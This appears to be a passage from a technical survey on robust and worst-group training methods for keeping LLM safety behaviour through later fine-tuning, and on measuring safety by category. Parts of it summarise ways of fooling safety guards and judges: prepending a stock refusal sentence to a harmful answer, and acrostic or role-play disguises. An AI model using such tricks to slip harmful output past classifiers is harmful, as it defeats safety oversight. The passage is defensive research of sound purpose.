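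CVaR would also favour the disputed prompts. Counting only the decision to refuse or answer, each of the 40 has a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. A clearly harmful prompt that the model refuses with probability 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, although it is the one that more training could improve. The average loss on the disputed prompts cannot fall below 0.67, which the model already achieves, so their excess loss is zero, while that of the clearly harmful prompt is 0.22. To use this correction, a developer would need several labels for each prompt to estimate how much people disagree.

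Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, deal with a similar problem in general preference data. When a robust objective limits the KL divergence between the worst-case distribution and the training data, an example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate. They multiply each loss by a factor h that estimates how closely the example resembles trusted human preferences, and minimise

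$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{h_i \ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a mislabelled example has a loss of 3.0 and a fragile one has a loss of 1.2. With λ = 1 and no correction, the mislabelled example gets about six times the weight of the fragile one. If h is 0.2 for the mislabelled example and 0.9 for the fragile one, the fragile one gets about seven times the weight of the mislabelled one.

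On one preference dataset, this raised the win rate of DPO from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral-7B. The second gain is well within the variation between runs. The factor comes from classifiers trained on labels from the same kind of data to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. It can probably detect careless mistakes that look unlike the rest of the data, but is less likely to detect a genuine dispute, where either answer might look normal.

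*DARC* (2026) instead handles disagreement after training. It chooses among a model's possible answers by their average score minus a penalty for how much the scores vary, which is equivalent to taking the worst case over a chi-square ball. Such a ball gives more weight to disputed examples when used in training, but here it makes disputed answers less likely to be chosen.

### Few errors at release, many after fine-tuning

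On Waterbirds, the mistakes that matter are those the classifier makes straight after training. A safety-trained model may make almost no mistakes at release but many after someone else has fine-tuned it. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train three models on safety comparisons, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, averaged over three runs.

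| Model | After safety training | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% |

A rate of 0.06% is about one harmful answer in 1,560. If the model did as well on its training prompts, JTT's error set would be nearly empty. Yet later fine-tuning removed most of the refusals. VAA avoids this problem by collecting errors after a simulated fine-tuning. Mistral also started out much safer than Vicuna and ended up less safe. Similarly, within a single model, Tiny Aya Global, some languages started out safer than others and ended up less safe.

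Needless refusals are probably most common at release, and harmful answers after later fine-tuning, which tends to make models refuse less. An objective that measures errors on harmless and harmful requests at release would therefore tend to overestimate the share that comes from harmless requests.

### Adding safety examples to the later training

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can add safety examples to the customer's data, so it does not have to predict the damage as far in advance. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested which examples to add. It used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

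A classifier sorted the pool by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In ten trials with 50 examples of one type, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most, more than safe answers that engaged with a harmful instruction. The most consistent method then chose only these refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The table shows the share of attack prompts that got an unsafe answer with this method and with random selection.

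| Safety examples added | Random selection | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Balancing the categories helped most at around 150 examples. From 350 onwards, the difference was within the margins of error. This is probably because a small random sample can miss some categories, while a larger one covers them all. The number of examples mattered far more than how they were chosen, as in the *Pharmacist* experiments.

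With 100 examples, a related method cut the average harm score by 41%, from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. Those examples are 0.5% of the training data, although the abstract gives 0.05%. With 100 randomly selected examples, the score fell by 22%.

Balancing uses equal numbers of examples from every category and does not try to identify the fragile ones. It corresponds to the simple balancing that nearly matched group DRO on images. A next step would be to test whether drawing more examples from the categories that a simulation had shown to be weak works better than drawing equal numbers.

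### Group weights in preference training

Researchers have developed worst-group methods further for preference training than for refusals. DPO's loss on a single comparison is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right],$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before preference training and β is a constant. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer.

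In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues proposed Group Robust Preference Optimization, which shares the initials GRPO with a different method, the reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), the method of Ramesh and colleagues computes a separate DPO loss for each group's preferences and minimises the loss under the worst weighting of the groups. The groups can be populations of users with different preferences.

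Before training starts, the model is identical to π_ref, so every margin is zero and this loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every group. A category that the model already refuses 99% of the time therefore starts with the same loss as one that it refuses 60% of the time. Training then gives more weight to the categories whose margins grow most slowly, which are not necessarily the least safe. An advantage of the common starting point is that a group whose answers are hard to predict no longer starts with a higher loss.

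Xu and colleagues minimise the worst-case DPO loss over all preference distributions within a given distance of the training data, rather than over groups. They measure that distance with either KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance. A KL limit only allows the existing comparisons to be reweighted, while a Wasserstein limit also allows small changes to the comparisons themselves, because it measures how far the data would have to move. For a simple class of models, they prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data. In tests on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, their versions did better than ordinary DPO when the test preferences differed from those in training.

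Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, bring the groups back and add protection against changed prompts and changed preferences within each group. The protection against changed preferences also helps with disputed labels. If an adversary may flip a share ρ of the labels, the worst-case loss on a comparison with a positive margin becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \rho\, m.$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) and rises beyond that, whereas ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. For ρ = 0.1, the minimum is about 0.33, at a margin of about 2.2. A developer could set a larger ρ for a disputed category than for a clear one to stop the model from becoming overconfident about the disputed category.

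Their error bound again shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. With 50 comparisons in that group, the bound is about three times as large as with 5,000, and more data for the other groups does not lower it. A developer who suspects that a rare kind of request is fragile would do better to collect more comparisons of that kind.

Like group DRO itself, these methods offer no guarantee once later fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

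Others apply tail measures such as CVaR to preference training. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train a model to write answers that people would prefer to those of an opposing copy of itself. Suppose one answer wins 60% of the time against every opposing answer, while another wins 90% of the time against half of them and 30% against the rest. Both win 60% on average, but their method favours the first because the second wins only 30% of the time over the worst half of the opposing answers. Safety win rates improved consistently, including on kinds of harm held out of training, with no significant drop in the overall win rate.

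Their framework can also apply the tail measure to prompts, as CVaR would for refusals. But they point out that this affects only the course of training and leaves the ideal answer to each prompt unchanged, so their main experiments apply the measure to opponents. This result resembles the theorems about reweighting.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of harm scores. It requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Models trained this way were less harmful than models trained with methods that control only the average score, and about as helpful.

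To test directly whether JTT or CVaR helps a model retain its safety behaviour, researchers would have to reweight the harmful prompts themselves, fine-tune the model for another purpose, and then check which refusals remain. Results on opponents or on harm at release cannot replace this test.

### Groups formed by difficulty

Worst-group training normally starts from fixed groups, but a developer can also form them during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* does this for mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem repeatedly, and the method keeps a running estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. It groups the problems by this estimate, with ranges such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%. A problem changes groups only when its estimate has crossed the boundary by a set margin, so that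 chance fluctuations don't move it back and forth.

One version then applies group DRO to a running average of each range's mean loss, so a range does not gain weight just because it contains many problems. Another version leaves those weights alone and changes how many answers the model samples for each problem, without changing the total. The best allocation scales with the square root of the training signal's variance, so a range with four times the variance gets twice as many samples.

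The table shows the relative improvement in pass@8 over ordinary GRPO for three sizes of Qwen3 base model, trained on about 14,100 problems.

| Model size | Reweighting the problems | Reallocating the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

The two versions did about equally well, and the paper does not combine them. Both shifted emphasis during training from problems the model had already solved to ones it was just becoming able to solve.

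Reallocating the samples might help with harmful prompts on which the model almost always fails. If each sample has a 1% chance of being a safe answer, a set of eight contains at least one safe answer about 8% of the time, and a set of 32 about 28% of the time. If the model never answers a prompt safely, no number of samples will help, and the developer has to supply a safe answer.

Refusal training would need a different measure of difficulty, however. Pass@8 counts a mathematics problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but for a harmful request even one unsafe answer in eight is too many, since a user can ask again. A model that refuses a request half the time would have an almost perfect pass@8 of 99.6%, though the chance that all eight answers are safe is only 0.4%. A safety version should group prompts by the chance that all eight answers are safe, or by the share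 of safe answers.

### Safety classifiers with an empty group

Guard models classify prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, so they are much closer than refusal training to the tasks worst-group methods were designed for. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guards rely on a misleading cue much like the background in Waterbirds. Adding a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of a harmful answer can change the verdict to harmless.

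They tried three such sentences on 282 harmful answers. With the guard WildGuard, at least one of the sentences changed a correct verdict on 37.7% of the answers. With two sizes of another guard, GuardReasoner, the figures were 21.7% and 16.0%. The guards' training data may explain these results. WildGuard's includes 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. GuardReasoner's includes 43,074 answers to harmful prompts, of which 114 contain a refusal but are labelled harmful.

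Feng and colleagues did not test worst-group training, but these counts limit what it could do. No weighting can help WildGuard, because the group it gets wrong has no training examples. GuardReasoner's answers form four groups when divided by refusal and by label. Sampling these groups equally would use each of the 114 examples about 94 times in one pass through the data, compared with about 21 times for each example in the smallest Waterbirds group. With that much repetition, the guard might well memorise the 114 examples.

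Changing the data seems more promising. Two guards trained on data derived from the Aegis2 collection changed a correct verdict for only 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, not much more often than when the inserted sentence was unrelated to refusing. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain the harm or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing, so a stock refusal is a less reliable sign of a safe answer in that data. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that these answers made the difference. Feng and colleagues also switched off a small share of the components in each of the more vulnerable guards, which lowered their average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining.

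## Measuring retention when the worst group is unknown

A worst-group score is harder to estimate than an average. Each group has fewer test prompts than the whole benchmark, and the tester picks the worst group after seeing the scores, so its low score is partly due to bad luck.

Suppose a benchmark has 45 categories of harmful request with ten prompts each, and a model's true failure rate is 10% in every category. The overall failure rate on the 450 prompts will usually come out within three points of 10%. In a single category, the probability of three or more failures is

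$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10(0.1)(0.9^{9}) - 45(0.1^{2})(0.9^{8}) \approx 0.070,$$

and the probability that this happens in at least one of the 45 categories is

$$1 - (1 - 0.070)^{45} \approx 0.96.$$

A tester will therefore almost always find a category with a failure rate of 30% or more, even though the model has no weak category. On average, the worst category will show a rate of about 35%. Comparisons between training methods have the same problem. If two such models fail independently, their worst-category failure rates will differ by ten points or more nearly 60% of the time, so a method that changed nothing could easily appear to have helped the worst group.

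### Reducing the selection noise

The simplest remedy is to use more prompts. The measured failure rate of the worst of the 45 categories would average about 17% with 100 prompts per category and about 12% with 1,000.

It also helps to widen the confidence intervals to account for the number of categories. If a category has three failures in ten, the usual 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That interval allows a 5% chance of error for a category chosen in advance, not for one picked as the worst of 45. Dividing the 5% by 45 gives a corrected interval of about 2% to 81%, which is almost useless. With 30 failures in 100, the corrected interval is about 17% to 47%, which is enough to show that the true failure rate is above 10%.

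The tester can also choose the worst category on one half of the prompts and score it on the other half. Luck in the first half then doesn't affect the score, which would average 10% in the example. But if the first half is small, the tester will often choose the wrong category. Suppose one category really fails 30% of the time and the other 44 fail 10% of the time. With five prompts per category for choosing, the tester would pick the weak one only about 20% of the time, and the score would average 14%. With 50, the tester would pick it more than 90% of the time, and the score would average 28%.

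The same split helps when measuring forgetting, where a lucky score before fine-tuning can exaggerate a category's drop. The tester chooses the category using one half of the prompts and computes its scores before and after fine-tuning on the other half.

### Benchmarks that report by category

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is almost the same size as the example, with ten prompts for each of 44 categories. It tested 56 models, all now old. On average, the models complied with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, but most readily gave legal advice. Some developers want their models to give legal advice, so the category with the highest compliance is not necessarily a weakness. A developer has to decide which categories count before looking for the worst one.

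The benchmark also has 20 rephrasings of every prompt, including five translations. Grouping by phrasing gives 440 prompts per group instead of ten, so comparisons between phrasings are much more precise. Adding technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested this way. Encrypted prompts mostly lowered compliance, because the models wrote nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. A tester who uses unusual phrasings should therefore check that the model understands them.

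AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has far more prompts per category. For each language, MLCommons lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazards, so each hazard has about 1,000 private prompts. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a separate grade for each hazard, based mainly on comparing the model's rate of unsafe answers with a reference system's. This comparison partly adjusts for hazards that are difficult for every model, much as excess loss does in training. The margin of error can still span several grades, and the automatic evaluator is the largest source of error.

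Running a small benchmark repeatedly doesn't make up for having few prompts. JailbreakBench, one of two benchmarks that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, has 100 prompts in ten categories. Averaging over their ten seeds reduces the randomness from attacks and answers, but not from the selection of prompts.

### Judges that make more mistakes on some groups

More prompts do not correct a biased judge. Let r be the true share of harmful answers in a group, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The measured harmful score is

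$$h = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose two categories both have r = 10% and s = 80%, but f is 2% in the first and 12% in the second. Their measured scores are 9.8% and 18.8%. Testing more prompts would only make the tester more confident that r differs between the categories, when it is the same in both.

Real automatic graders make different mistakes in different categories. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, of which humans marked 146 as harmful. The grader missed 76 of those and raised 233 false alarms. Violence accounted for 118 of the false alarms and sexual content for 34 of the misses, so the grader would tend to make a model look worse on violence and better on sexual content than it is.

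A safety judge's accuracy can depend even more on how a request is phrased than on its category. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 35,508 answers from four Chinese models, using prompts that disguised a harmful request in 21 ways. One disguise asks for lines of text whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. Each judge caught only 1% to 14% of the harmful answers to these prompts, though this disguise produced more harmful answers than almost any other. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged nearly every safe answer to three kinds of role-play prompt. The other six judges' disagreement with the reference labels varied much less across categories, from 14% to 24%. Strong language models produced most of those labels and human experts checked a sample, so some of the disagreements may come from mistakes in the labels.

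Judges are also less consistent on some subjects than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated the same answers into five languages and asked six judges whether each version was safe. The five judges that could be compared across subjects were all more consistent on violence and similar harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement across languages was 0.80 on violence and similar harms and 0.46 on regulated advice, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of the answers about violence were refusals, which are probably easier to judge.

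For retention, the question is how these mistakes affect the change. If s and f stay the same during fine-tuning,

$$h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}} = (s-f)\,(r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}).$$

Comparing harm rates before and after fine-tuning cancels out false alarms but does not correct for missed harm. With a detection rate of s = 80% and a false-alarm rate of f = 2%, a true rise of 20 points is measured as 15.6 points. If s is 10%, as it might be for disguised requests, the same rise is measured as 1.6 points, and the group that lost the most safety could look like one of the most stable.

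Fine-tuning can also change s and f, because it changes the model's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the answers, although its sample contained only answers that another judge had flagged. In the Tiny Aya experiments, the classifier raised more false alarms on Korean answers after fine-tuning. The best safeguard is to have people label answers from every group, sampled before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

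### Variation between runs

The differences between random seeds that Cao and colleagues found also appear in other experiments. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds per combination, and tested them on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, compliance with harmful requests was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

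Some of this variation comes from sampling the answers. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), repeating a test of 100 attack prompts with five generation seeds gave standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. Variation between training runs can be larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about safety, found that it was roughly twice the sampling variation.

If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and the tester gives R runs the same n prompts, the standard error of a group's average failure rate p is roughly

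$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With σ = 5 points, p = 10%, one run and 100 prompts, the standard error is 5.8 points. Using 1,000 prompts lowers it only to 5.1, while using five runs with the original 100 prompts lowers it to 3.7. Beyond a certain number of prompts, a tester gains more by repeating the fine-tuning than by adding prompts.

### A test with hidden groups

Private prompts can show whether a model has merely memorised the public ones. They do not show how it handles kinds of request that its developer never considered, because AILuminate's 12 hazards are public. A test of worst-group training for unknown groups has to hide entire groups:

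1. Divide the harmful prompts by category, language and phrasing, and set some groups aside. Keep them out of the safety data, the simulated fine-tuning and the validation data.
2. Train one model with the worst-group method, one with the same method but random groups, and one on the average loss. Use several seeds for each.
3. Measure the harmful score in every hidden group, and over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble them.
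4. Fine-tune each model on several tasks, some of them benign and some with a harmful share, again with several seeds.
5. Repeat the measurements on the same prompts, and measure accuracy on the new task.
6. Repeat the whole test with other groups hidden.

Hiding the groups from tuning matters because methods such as JTT depend heavily on labelled validation data. The hidden groups should also differ clearly from the remaining ones. If a tester hides fraud but leaves in phishing, the model may learn almost everything it needs to handle fraud from the phishing examples. The test is more reliable with a base model than with a chat model, whose earlier safety training may already have covered the hidden groups.

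The scores from before fine-tuning are necessary to tell a smaller drop from a higher starting point. Suppose the share of safe answers in one hidden group changes as follows:

| Training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Method A | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Method B | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

Methods A and B look equally good after fine-tuning. Method A made the model safer at the start but did not reduce the drop in safe answers compared with average-loss training, whereas method B halved it. Method A does look slightly better than average-loss training when retention is measured as a proportion, since it kept 68% of its original safe answers and average-loss training kept 63%. Publishing the scores from before and after fine-tuning lets readers make either comparison.

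### What researchers have already tested

Researchers have carried out most parts of this test in separate studies. Ung and colleagues measured every group before and after later training, averaging over three seeds, but their safety training included all the groups. Hawkins and colleagues compared refusals before and after fine-tuning in several languages, but did not test a worst-group method. Chen and colleagues tested one, VAA, but without the per-group and pre-fine-tuning scores that this test requires.

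Other studies, such as that of Horwitz and colleagues, kept some material out of training but measured safety without later fine-tuning. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) reported safety, usefulness and over-refusal together for models that use software tools. On held-out tasks, its training method lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 81% to 54% and raised the model's rate of completing the user's task from 13% to 39%. Refusals of harmless tasks fell from 10.4% to 8.2%.

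None of these studies combines hidden groups with later fine-tuning. A small first experiment would be to repeat the ToxiGenQA experiment by Ung and colleagues with three or four of its 13 demographic groups left out of the safety training, once with average-loss training and once with group DRO on the remaining groups. This would show whether protecting the included groups helps or harms the omitted ones after the model learns a new task, though it would not measure refusals.
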